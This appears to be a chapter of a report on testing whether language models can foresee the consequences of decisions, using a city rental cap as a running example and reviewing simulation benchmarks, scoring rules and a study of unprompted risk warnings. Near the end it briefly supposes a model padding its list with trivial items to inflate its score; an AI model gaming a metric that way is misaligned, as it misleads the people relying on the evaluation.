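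Models may also tend to understate the gap between what people say and what they do. In Li and Ji's simulations with GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between belief and action was 0.39, compared with 0.11 in people. When the prompt had the model reason from values to behaviour, this correlation rose to 0.75, and the correlation between a message's effects on belief and on action reached 0.82. Li and Ji also told the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes, and more slowly. This improved the estimated effect on action for one of the three messages they tested, made almost no difference for another and made the estimate considerably worse for the third.

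## Simulated worlds where both choices can be played out

Researchers can observe both outcomes of a choice in a simulated city, which is impossible in a real one. They save the simulation on a chosen date, copy it, pass the cap in only one copy, and run both. Both copies start with the same housing market, which removes the confounding that spoils comparisons between real cities. The simulation also generates its future afresh, so that future cannot have been in any model's training data.

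### How paired runs work

A single pair of runs is not enough to measure an effect, because simulations use random numbers to decide events such as whether a fire breaks out, and chance can push the copies further apart after they diverge. Researchers therefore run each copy many times with fresh random numbers. If rents rise sharply in 400 of 1,000 runs with the cap and in 500 of 1,000 without it, the cap lowers the chance of a sharp rise by 10 percentage points, give or take about 4.

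Repeating a simulation also makes scoring more precise. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its true probability is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is due to chance. Researchers can't separate the two with only one outcome, but 1,000 runs give them a good estimate of q, so they can score the error alone.

### Two changes to a strategy game

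In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight one another. They paused 11 games at turn 60 and wrote a report on each, with tables of every civilisation's cities, technologies, treasury and territory. Language models read the reports and answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones about the game 30 to 210 turns later. For a numerical question, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240, the model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The models almost never got facts in the reports wrong, so their errors came mainly from forecasting.

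Those questions are about forecasting events. To test whether models can take an action into account, the researchers edited saved games, changing a civilisation's government to a republic in one test and adding 500 gold to its treasury in the other. Nine models made forecasts before and after the researchers told them about the change, and both sets were scored against what happened in the edited game. Every model's Brier score was better in the second set, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

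These gains don't show that the models predicted the effects correctly, because neither score uses the unedited game and so neither measures the difference between the edited and unedited games. Suppose a civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching 25 cities with or without the republic. A model that forecasts 30% at first and 50% after being told about the republic improves its expected score by 0.04, although it predicted an effect of 20 percentage points and the true effect is zero. The June version of the benchmark also checked each forecast against a single run, so some of the gains may be luck.

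The researchers also checked whether phrasing a question as a conditional would by itself change the forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with an empty condition and 0.360 with the republic as the condition. The paper does not specify which game's outcomes these scores use. If they use the unedited game's, the rise to 0.360 means only that the model changed its forecasts because of something that never happened in that game. If the last score uses the edited game's, the model's forecasts for the republic were much worse than answering 50% every time. In either case, the model responded to the content of the condition rather than its wording, but the test does not show that its response was right.

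### The right direction and the wrong size

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later test also set in Freeciv, measured the effects themselves. It ran each saved game with a real edit, with a placebo edit that should make almost no difference, and twice with no edit. The real edits included giving a civilisation money, changing how its ruler felt about the others, and making disasters more frequent. Each model forecast the same quantities with and without the edit, and the researchers compared the difference between its two forecasts with the actual difference between the runs.

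The main score is 1 minus the total error in the predicted effects divided by the total size of the true effects. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a cap lowers the average rent by $20 and a model predicts a $50 drop, the score is 1 − 30/20, or −0.5. The model predicted the right direction, but predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in the main setting all of them scored below zero on predicting the size. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. Random differences between runs make a high score harder to reach, but they do not explain the negative scores, because a model could always get zero by predicting no effect. The models overreacted to edits. Opus 5 changed its forecasts 88% as much for placebo edits as for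 real ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol changed its forecasts slightly more for the placebos.

Sol did much better when it had tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from hundreds of other games. Its score on size rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and its response to placebos fell to 14% of its response to real edits. Much of the overreaction therefore seems to come from not knowing how much each thing matters in the game. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts for economists' trials in Vivalt's study may have been close to the right size because economists have published many earlier trials of similar programmes. A council might get forecasts closer to the right size by giving its assistant the results of caps in other cities.

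Models that made accurate ordinary forecasts were not always good at predicting the effects of a choice. GLM-5.3 was the most accurate at forecasting the game's numbers but scored only half as well as Opus 5 at predicting the direction of effects. Four models also advised another model that was playing the game. Compared with letting the player review its own plan, advice from Kimi K3, the best ordinary forecaster of the four, lowered the player's score, while advice from Opus 5 and Sol raised it. In one game, the player had treated a possible loss as certain. Opus 5 corrected this and had it spend its remaining gold on one well-placed defender, which saved two cities. With only four advisers, the pattern is suggestive at best.

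In November, a new version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) added two more simulators and ran each saved world 1,000 times. One of the simulators covers an epidemic among 5,000 people. Language models read a report on the first 20 days and forecast how many more people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But their average error was about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%, perhaps because near-universal vaccination ends the epidemic, while partial vaccination may or may not stop it. A cap that still allows 2,000 licences is more like partial vaccination.

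The reports contained enough information for the models to do better. For the epidemic without a vaccine, a standard set of equations applied to the report's figures forecast more accurately than 17 of the 24 models. As in June, these scores measure how well a model forecasts the changed world and do not isolate the effect of the change.

Lee and colleagues also tested conditional forecasts in Freeciv by revealing one later event, such as a civilisation losing three cities, and asking the same question again. Where the event mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they so often moved them by the wrong amount that, on average, the forecasts were no more accurate than before.

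### How accuracy falls with distance

Simulations can cover long delays in minutes, so researchers can use them to measure how quickly foresight declines as the delay grows. The table shows the average scores of the nine models in the June version of *ForecastBench-Sim*.

| Turns ahead | Brier score on yes-or-no questions | Normalised error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 | 0.134 |
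| 210 | 0.264 | 0.639 |

The researchers measured error on numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole range a model gives with the actual number. If a model is certain of a single number, the score is how far that number is from the actual one. The researchers divided the score by a fixed amount for each quantity, such as 40 for cities and 2,000 for gold, so an error of 0.639 is about as bad as being certain of a number that is off by 26 cities or 1,280 gold.

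The Brier score was worst at 150 turns, at 0.287, and then improved slightly. From the middle of the range onward, it was around or above 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Yes-or-no questions make the decline in accuracy look milder because the penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1, however far the world has moved from what the model expected.

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because small accidents early in a game lead to very different games later. Errors also grow because the numbers being forecast get bigger as civilisations grow. But the models' own shortcomings also contribute. In the November version, the researchers subtracted the error that even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make, and the remaining error was still more than twice as large at 150 turns ahead as at 30.

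A turn doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days, so the council cannot use these figures to judge how much to trust a two-year forecast. People may not do any better. Ten volunteers answered 24 of the numerical questions, and their average forecast was no more accurate than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### Outcomes outside the stated range

If a model's percentiles are right, one outcome in ten should fall below its 10th percentile. In forecasts of treasuries 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the outcomes did. If a model made similar errors in forecasting tax income, a council that based its budget on the 10th percentile would run short about half the time.

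Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, looked into why. In 91% of the games, the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak, but the models had read roughly 60 turns of growth and expected it to continue. More capable models extended the growth further, which raised the upper percentiles of their forecasts but left the lower ones unchanged. They were more accurate than weaker models at 30 turns and less accurate at 210.

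More capable models again did worse at forecasting invented epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until the authorities intervened, but they did better when cases grew linearly before falling. In a test with real data from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

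In the November version, which used newer models and 1,000 runs of each game, more capable models were more accurate at every distance, and the typical forecast was too low rather than too high. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when 25% should have. Forecasts were also too low for real measles records from 1928 to 1962, where 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile at 20 weeks. The November questions covered more quantities, including captured cities and completed wonders, which had barely begun to appear by turn 60, so models may overestimate growth in some quantities and underestimate it in others. It is therefore unclear whether greater capability makes forecasts worse. In both versions, outcomes fell outside the models' ranges far too often. In the November Freeciv test, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 22% to 77%.

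When asked about a specific rare event, the models overestimate its probability. Another part of the November version tests forecasts of disasters and other changes over the next three to ten game years in Micropolis, a free version of the city-building game SimCity. The rare events in this test had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A constant forecast of 5% would have beaten all 24 models, although choosing 5% requires knowing that the events are rare. If models behave the same way with real cities, they may exaggerate the risk when a council asks about a fire in an illegal basement flat and give too narrow a range when it asks about tax income.

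### Delays that mislead people and models

Business schools have long used a simulation, the beer game, to teach how badly people handle delays. Four companies form a chain from a shop to a factory, and each orders from the next. Because goods take time to arrive, a player who runs low tends to order more, forget what is already on its way, and order again. The deliveries then all arrive at once. Small changes in customer demand become large swings in factory orders, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

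Models can do much better than people at managing a simulated supply chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with teams drawn from more than 100 students. A small model, Qwen-3 4B, cut costs by 77% without any help, and by about 80% with a spending limit and information about customer demand.

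But the results were unstable. In 30 runs with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst run. With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied more between runs for companies further up the chain. The variation also grew over time, because an odd early order changed the stock levels that later orders responded to. Taking the most common of 100 answers for each order did not make the outcomes more stable, although averaging repeated answers does improve event forecasts. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound policy for managing stock, so asking again mostly reproduced the same mistakes.

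*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) used the beer game for a paired test. The same model ran all four companies. A typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port that supplied one of them, the importer, for three days. In one version the companies received a warning six days before the possible closure and an update four days later, and in the other they received neither. The table compares the models with a simple rule under which only the importer stocks up, by the amount it can expect to lose.

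| Who places the orders | Extra stock ordered (rule = 1) | Cost in normal weather | Change in cost due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1.00 | 593 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 1,051 | +169 |

(The extra stock is for cases where the update raised the chance of a closure.) The warning raised average costs for every model, even when the port did close. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet paid more in all ten sequences of customer demand the researchers tried.

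Each order looked prudent. Sonnet's shop, for example, gave a possible port closure as its reason for ordering a small buffer. But Sonnet's wholesaler also stocked up, which depleted the importer's stock just before the port closed, and the importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet also took little account of goods already on their way. Its importer gave them 27% of the weight it gave to stock on hand, and its other companies gave them less or none. People in a classic experiment gave them 34%, and the other three models gave them 47% to 90%.

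These models ran at a low reasoning setting, and each company could see only its own stock, so the results may not reflect the models' best performance. The results still illustrate how advice that is sensible for one user can do harm when everyone follows it, a danger that tests of single forecasts miss. If most of the city's owners ask the same assistant how to prepare for the cap, they may all get the same answer.

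*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) combines delayed effects with a competitor that reacts. Models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Advertising and research cost money immediately but paid off weeks later, if at all. Whenever the company improved its product, the competitor raised customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement. Only three of 16 models finished any of their three runs with more than $1 million. The most successful model, Claude Fable 5, reached $12.6 million, while a simple set of fixed rules reached $15.8 million. The comparison favors the rules because the researchers had tuned them for this simulation.

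Each week, the researchers also asked the models to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors early on than three models that went bankrupt in every run. This fits the idea that foresight helps, although stronger models are probably also better at everything else the job requires. When the researchers removed the competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better, which suggests that much of the difficulty in such decisions comes from how other people react.

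### Worlds without people

The main objection to these tests is that they include no real people. Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues accept that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. The competitor in *CEO-Bench* also reacts by a formula. Many of the effects that worry the council come from people looking for a way around the rules, such as an owner who offers stays one day too long to count as short-term. A simulated city contains that loophole only if a programmer thought of it. A model could predict every paired run correctly and still be wrong about how real owners would respond.

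Simulations isolate one necessary skill, which is revising the right forecasts by the right amount after learning of a change. No real-world test can measure this skill as cleanly. If a model reacts as strongly to an irrelevant edit as to a relevant one, the lack of people in the simulation does not excuse the error.

I find the reply convincing about what the tests measure, but less so about what they predict.

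Training data contains far more about housing than about unusual positions in Freeciv, so a poor score in the game may understate how well models can predict the effects of a real cap. Sol's improvement with a manual also suggests this. A good score might also overstate this ability, because the game has no owners looking for loopholes.

Language models can play the other people in a simulated world, which adds reactions that nobody programmed. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six models ran the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain, negotiating and trading with one another for 90 simulated days. But a paired test in such a world is reliable only to the extent that the simulated people react as real people would, and in the vaccination trials, models playing participants gave erratic estimates of the effects. A model might also do well because it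 can predict how other models behave, which would not help the council predict how its landlords would react.

Model rankings in simulated worlds resemble rankings on real events. In the November version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, the models' overall ranking correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus and 0.86 with that on Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, but only 0.37 with that on ForecastBench. However, those benchmarks test event forecasts, and more capable models tend to do better on all of them. A more relevant check would be to test the same models on both paired simulations and unpublished field trials like Vivalt's, and see whether the models that judge effect sizes well in one also do so in the other.

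## Scoring an open-ended list of consequences

In the simulations, backtests and field trials, researchers chose which outcome the model had to forecast. To test whether a model can think of the consequences itself, they have to ask an open question, such as what the cap might lead to, and score whatever the model lists.

### Recall and precision

The scorers first need a reference list of effects that occurred. Suppose the council passes the cap, and two years later independent evaluators find six consequences. They rate the importance of each from 1 to 5 and check which ones appear in two models' earlier predictions.

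| Consequence that occurred | Importance | Model with the long list | Model with the short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some owners switch to long-term tenants | 4 | Named | Named |
| Many owners let without a licence | 4 | Named | Named |
| Tourist-tax income falls | 3 | Named | Missed |
| Hotel prices rise | 2 | Named | Missed |
| Letting companies buy up licences | 2 | Named | Missed |
| Owners let basements with no fire exit | 5 | Missed | Named |

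The long list had 40 items, five of them real, and the short list had four items, three of them real. Recall is the share of real consequences that are on the list, and precision is the share of items on the list that are real. Weighted recall is the summed importance of the real consequences on the list, divided by the summed importance of all real consequences, which is 20 here.

| | Long list | Short list |
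|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Weighted recall | 15/20 = 0.75 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| Precision | 5/40 = 0.13 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The long list has higher recall but much lower precision. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. But the council may not care about both equally. If its staff have time to look into only four items, four picked at random from the long list would include 0.5 real consequences on average, while the short list would give them three. If they can look into all 40, the long list is more useful, although it misses the fire risk.

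The weights are a matter of judgment, and a hotel owner and a tenant would choose different ones. A method from *UtilityBench* (2026), which measures how serious the consequences of models' errors are, could help set them. Judges pick which errors in a small set would have the greatest and least consequences, rather than rating each error, and *UtilityBench* combines many such choices into one scale. Its judges are language models, but a council could ask residents.

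### Deciding whether two items match

Someone also has to decide whether "some hosts will ignore the rules" is the same consequence as "many owners let without a licence". A computer that only compares the words will miss paraphrases. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared lists of hazards from different models, first by shared words and then by similarity in meaning. Comparing words gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower. Comparing meanings probably finds too many matches, since they treat its result as an upper limit.

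Broad categories make matching easier but give credit for vague warnings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the American financial regulator to check whether the companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. With risks divided into 24 types, in 50% of cases the companies had not disclosed the relevant type either before the incident or in their next filing. This share fell to 42% with seven broader types and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted, even though the companies' foresight was the same.

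Even with 24 types, almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A model could likewise warn the council that "people may find ways around the cap" and receive credit for every loophole owners found. A fair matching rule should therefore require each item to specify who does what, and count five rewordings of one effect as one item.

### The benchmark of second-order policy effects

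Shu's benchmark, released in August 2026, shows how much a score can depend on whether it penalises long lists. Its 96 policy cases cover eight areas, including housing, health and finance. The main score covers both the side effects a method names and the action it picks:

Q = 0.42R + 0.34M + 0.14E + 0.10B

R is recall of side effects, M gives partial credit for an action close to the expert's choice, E is the share of exact matches with that choice, and B measures what Shu calls burden-control efficiency. A program called the side-effect simulator had the highest score, 0.945, compared with 0.879 for a method based on feedback loops.

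The scoring formula does not include precision. The simulator's recall was 0.19 higher than the feedback method's. After weighting, that difference contributes 0.080 to the simulator's score, more than its overall lead of 0.066. The simulator did worse on both measures of choosing an action.

Shu addressed this in a separate audit of seven "channels" through which a policy can go wrong: capture, gaming (such as using loopholes), burden shift, instability, uncertainty, irreversibility and distributional risk (harm that falls unequally). For each case, the audit identifies the most important channels and checks whether each method named them.

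| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy memo | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| Simulator, naming all seven channels | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| Simulator, limited to three channels | 0.846 | 0.681 |
| Simulator, limited to two channels | 0.741 | 0.786 |

The simulator's perfect recall required no foresight, because it named all seven channels in each of the 96 cases. Its precision of 0.424 means that about three of the seven mattered in an average case, so picking three at random would give a recall of about 0.43 and the same precision. The simulator did much better than that when limited to three channels, so its ranking contains information about the answer key.

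That information may come from the way Shu built the test. The simulator is a rule-based program whose inputs are hand-coded numbers for each policy's risk of capture, gaming and similar problems. It does not infer from a description of a rental cap what owners might do. Shu designed both the coding and the audit, so the simulator may agree with the answer key partly because both reflect the same person's view of the policy. The only check on the coding was a second internal pass over 32 cases.

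The sources for each case identify the policy but do not establish what happened after it took effect. The labels therefore record the risks considered important in Shu's coding, which may not have been the policies' actual consequences. Naming a channel is also much easier than naming a consequence. "Gaming" would be a correct answer for the rental cap, but the council would not know from it to watch for stays one day too long to count as short-term.

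### From plausible lists to expert answers

Earlier tests of language models mostly checked whether the models' lists seemed reasonable. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two analysts sorted a model's suggestions about what could go wrong with a water heater into useful, not useful and incorrect. This measures something like precision, but not what the model left out. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT identified more correct hazards with general prompts, but gave more pertinent answers with prompts based on a particular engineering method.

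Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, showed that a list of impacts can be incomplete even if nearly every item on it is plausible. They took 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and asked GPT-4 for one negative impact of each. They rated 99.4% of the answers "very plausible". But none of the answers fell into their categories for AI-generated content, such as fake images that people cannot detect, or for the safety of autonomous systems, such as cars and drones. Only four concerned the governance of AI, compared with 37 of the impacts in the articles.

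A much smaller model, Mistral-7B, covered all ten categories after extra training on impacts described in news articles, although 9% of its answers were not negative impacts. The articles included speculation as well as harms that had occurred, so the test measured whether the models' concerns were as varied as journalists', not whether the models could foresee consequences.

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) found in *Simulating Policy Impacts* that GPT-4 also repeated itself within a topic. When they asked for ten stories about how AI could affect well-being, nine were about mental harm and none were about physical harm. They got more variety by naming a specific impact in each prompt, but a council that can name the impact has already thought of it. They then had 234 people rate the stories on qualities such as plausibility and severity, which measures how convincing the stories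 were.

People's lists have gaps too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers had listed for AI with 869 recorded incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both groups had given too little attention. Rao and colleagues suggest that people overlook such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The council faces the same difficulty with owners who look for loopholes. Many developers had also made little effort to list risks, since 96% of the risk sections in their documentation were exact copies of others.

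More recent tests compare models' answers with experts'. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 hazard analyses that safety engineers had written for car makers. Nine models read about a traffic situation in which a car accelerates by itself, described the resulting hazard and rated its risk.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible accounts of hazards but rate risks poorly. Their results suggest the accounts were also weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models nearly always scored above 0.9 for identifying who was at risk, but the description they were given already mentioned the other road users and whether the car had a driver. The best score for explaining how the accident would unfold in that situation was 0.20.

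The models often left out details that affect the danger, such as a bend or a slippery road. The best model's risk ratings had an F1 of 0.261, averaged so that rare risk levels counted as much as common ones. A few simple rules scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a car was already slowing down and a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver could probably avoid an accident, but the model treated the situation as nearly uncontrollable and rated the risk two levels too high. A model that makes this kind of mistake may list the right consequences but direct attention to the wrong ones.

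*SAFARI* always starts from the same fault, so the models did not have to think of what might go wrong first. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the council's problem by testing whether models could identify whom an AI policy would affect. The models chose from 12 broad groups, such as model developers, and predicted whether each affected group would benefit or lose. Large models from 2024 reached an F1 of at most 0.43 on who would be affected, while a small model with extra training on earlier policies reached 0.62. Giving the large models examples of similar policies made them more selective, which improved their F1 slightly but lowered their recall by more than ten percentage points, so they missed more of the affected groups.

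Effects further down a causal chain are probably even harder to foresee. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a study of simulated social experiments, found that simulated effects matched the direction of the reference effects less often in tasks with longer causal chains. A benchmark should therefore report recall separately for effects one, two and three steps away. Otherwise, a model could get a high average by naming hotel prices while missing everything that follows from them.

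Some tools try to make lists complete by having a program generate every case the model must consider. In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, a model first lists who controls what in a system, and the program then creates a slot for each action and each of four ways it could be unsafe. The model has to fill every slot with a hazard or a reason why there is none. This keeps the model from skipping cases only for the actions it listed. If it omitted basements, for example, there would be no slot for the fire risk.

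### Why the answer key is uncertain

A reference list for the rental cap would have to include only effects the cap caused. If tourist-tax income falls in a year when an airline also cancels flights to the city, the evaluators may disagree about whether the fall belongs on the list. Le and colleagues had two people label the same 90 pairs of policies and organisations as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain, and they agreed on 72%. When both chose benefit or harm, they chose the same one 95% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a policy had a clear effect on an organisation at all, which evaluators would also have to decide when compiling a reference list.

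Some effects never enter the records. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents Allmendinger and colleagues studied, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes under-reporting of harm from AI as systemic. News reports also favour sudden events over slow ones. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, the subjects researchers emphasised, such as governance and effects on society, accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. The researchers may have worried about the wrong things, or the databases may record gradual harm to society poorly.

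This problem remains even in a simulation. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which tests models that operate software, detects the effects of an action from changes in a simulated world, but placing an order in that world does not reduce the customer's balance, so such cases had to be labeled by hand.

If the answer key omits a real effect, a model that names the effect gets a precision score that is too low, and a model that also misses it gets a recall score that is too high. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), some of the links a model made between hazards and the losses they could cause appeared false but were valid, and the experts who wrote the answer key had overlooked them. Experts' answers can also contain details that the model had no way to know. One reference answer in *SAFARI* mentions a downhill road, and the paper criticises a model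 for leaving out such context, although the scenario as printed does not mention a slope.

Comparing a list with past events has a related weakness, because it can penalize correct warnings about something new. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) had models invent aviation incidents and scored each by its similarity to the closest real report in a set the models had not seen. A high score shows that an invented incident is realistic, but a low score doesn't show that a warning is wrong. Crews and controllers submitted the real reports voluntarily, so hazards that nobody noticed are missing from the set.

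Even with a complete record of what happened, precision (the share of listed consequences that occur) penalizes sound warnings that did not come true. Suppose a model lists ten consequences, each with a real 20% chance of occurring. On average two of them occur, so the model's expected precision is 0.20 even though it made no mistake. Scoring by precision therefore rewards models for leaving out unlikely dangers.

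A warning can lower a model's score if people heed it and prevent the harm. If the model warns of unlicensed letting and the council hires enough inspectors to prevent it, the warning counts as a false positive, while a model that never mentioned the danger is not penalized. This is another case of Merton's self-defeating prediction. Publicity about a danger can also reduce it. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

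Many tests avoid these problems by having another language model judge the list, but this favors plausible prose. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) instructs its judge to give one point for any plausible second-order consequence and another for any plausible third-order one. For a tariff on computer chips, "more expensive electronics" and then "international trade disputes" would earn both points, whether or not either happened. This scoring cannot distinguish a model that foresees consequences from one that writes well about them. It may also give most models similar scores, since nearly every answer can earn full marks, as Allaham and Diakopoulos's 99.4% suggests. According to the HypoArena benchmark, comparing answers in pairs distinguishes models better than rating them from 1 to 5, but the judge may still choose the more persuasive answer over the more accurate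 one.

*SAFARI* uses a stricter method, in which a judge compares each answer with the engineers' own answer. Wu and colleagues checked 180 of the judge's scores against ratings by certified engineers and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for an engineer. But if the engineers' answer omits a hazard, the judge has no basis for rewarding a model that found it.

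### A probability, a date and a resolution rule

A better test would have the model turn each consequence on its list into a forecast that someone can check. Its entries for the rental cap might look like this:

| Consequence | Probability | Date | Counts as a yes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread unlicensed letting | 60% | 12 months after the cap starts | A count of the rental websites finds more than 500 listings without a licence (the item is void, neither yes nor no, if the city has more than ten inspectors by then) |
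| Higher hotel prices | 40% | 12 months | Average prices rise at least 5 percentage points more than in three named cities without a cap |
| A fire in an illegally let basement | 5% | 24 months | The fire service records at least one |

The rules settle most disputes about matching before anyone has a stake in the answer. The probabilities let a model mention unlikely dangers without risking a large penalty. If no fire occurs, the 5% warning adds a squared error of 0.0025, whereas a 60% warning would add 0.36.

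An average Brier score would still be easy to manipulate, because a model could add a hundred trivial items at 1%. The scorers could prevent this by measuring how much each forecast improves on a baseline. Let b be a baseline probability, such as the share of comparable cities where the effect occurred, p the model's probability, and x the outcome, as before. The model's gain on an item is

(b − x)² − (p − x)²

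If the baseline gives a consequence probability b, the model gives it p, and the true probability is q, the model's expected gain is (b − q)² − (p − q)². A model that gives p = q can therefore expect to gain (b − q)², which is never negative. It gains almost nothing from trivial items, because the baseline is already right about them, and gains most from consequences the baseline gets wrong. For example, if 20% of comparable cities had widespread unlicensed letting and the model gives it 60%, the model gains 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 if it happens and loses 0.32 if it does not. The scorers can multiply each result by the item's importance.

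To compare several models, the scorers would combine the models' lists, merge duplicates and give a model zero for any item it did not name. They should still search for consequences that no model named and report weighted recall separately, because a forecast score cannot penalise a model for an omission it shares with all the others. If a new kind of policy has no comparable cities, the baseline could come from a forecaster who sees each item but not the models' probabilities.

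The comparison with other cities strengthens the case that the cap caused a rise in hotel prices, but it does not prove it, since those cities may differ in other ways. If the council heeds the warning and hires twenty more inspectors, the condition about inspectors voids the first item, so the model is not penalized for its good advice but gets no credit for it either. The scorers could ask for a second forecast that assumes the extra inspectors, say 10%, and score that, but the original 60% forecast that led the council to hire them would remain untested.

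## Whether models use foresight when they give advice

A model could do well on every test so far and still give the council bad advice, because it might not use what it can foresee. Researchers therefore need to measure separately which consequences a model can predict when asked, which it mentions without being asked, and which change its recommendation.

### A three-stage test

One way to get all three is to question the same model twice. First, the council describes its problem and asks for a plan, without mentioning side effects. Then, in a fresh session, someone shows the model that plan and asks for the likely consequences of carrying it out, with a probability for each. Finally, a judge checks whether the original plan allowed for those consequences.

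If the council asked about consequences before requesting the plan, the question would remind the model to consider them, and the plan would no longer show what the model does by default. The second session has to be fresh because a model may defend the plan if the conversation shows that the model wrote it.

The judge should count only the consequences that ought to change the plan. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of widespread unlicensed letting, which would cost the city $2 million, and estimates that spending $300,000 on inspectors would cut the chance to 10%. The inspectors would save an expected $1 million (0.5 × $2 million), so by the model's own figures, leaving them out of the plan is a mistake. If the second session produces four consequences of this kind and the plan had allowed for only one, the model used a quarter of the relevant foresight it had. This test doesn't require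 waiting two years to see what happens, because it compares the advice only with the model's own predictions. It therefore cannot show whether those predictions are right.

A model can also allow for a consequence without mentioning it in the plan. It may have chosen 2,000 licences because the city can inspect that many homes. To find out, the judge can tell the model in another session that the city already has 50 inspectors. If repeated runs give the same plan either way, the shortage of inspectors probably didn't influence it.

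### Warnings that nobody asked for

*Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the risks models mention unasked with those they recognise when the danger is obvious. The researchers gave five models more than 1,000 ordinary requests whose answers could harm the environment if someone acted on them. In one, a user wanted to promote a fireworks show on a beach, which could leave debris and burn nests.

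A response passed if it offered a safe alternative or gave a specific warning. It failed if it helped the user but gave only a vague warning or none. GPT-5's plan for the fireworks included a beach clean-up and "wildlife-aware operations", while Doubao's plan only promoted the show. In a second version of the test, the user requested the harmful act itself, and the researchers counted specific warnings.

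| Model | Hidden harm, full answer | Hidden harm, short answer | Short answer with a reminder | Harm stated in the request, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 71% | 86% | 83% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 69% | 37% | 53% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 33% | 65% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67% | 38% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58% | 30% | 70% | 90% |

Four of the five models often failed to mention harms that they would probably have recognised if the user had stated them. GPT-5 had no such gap. For the other four, the gap was much larger when users asked for a short answer, and they helped without any warning in 43% to 48% of those cases. A warning about nests needs only a few words, though short answers leave less room for caveats.

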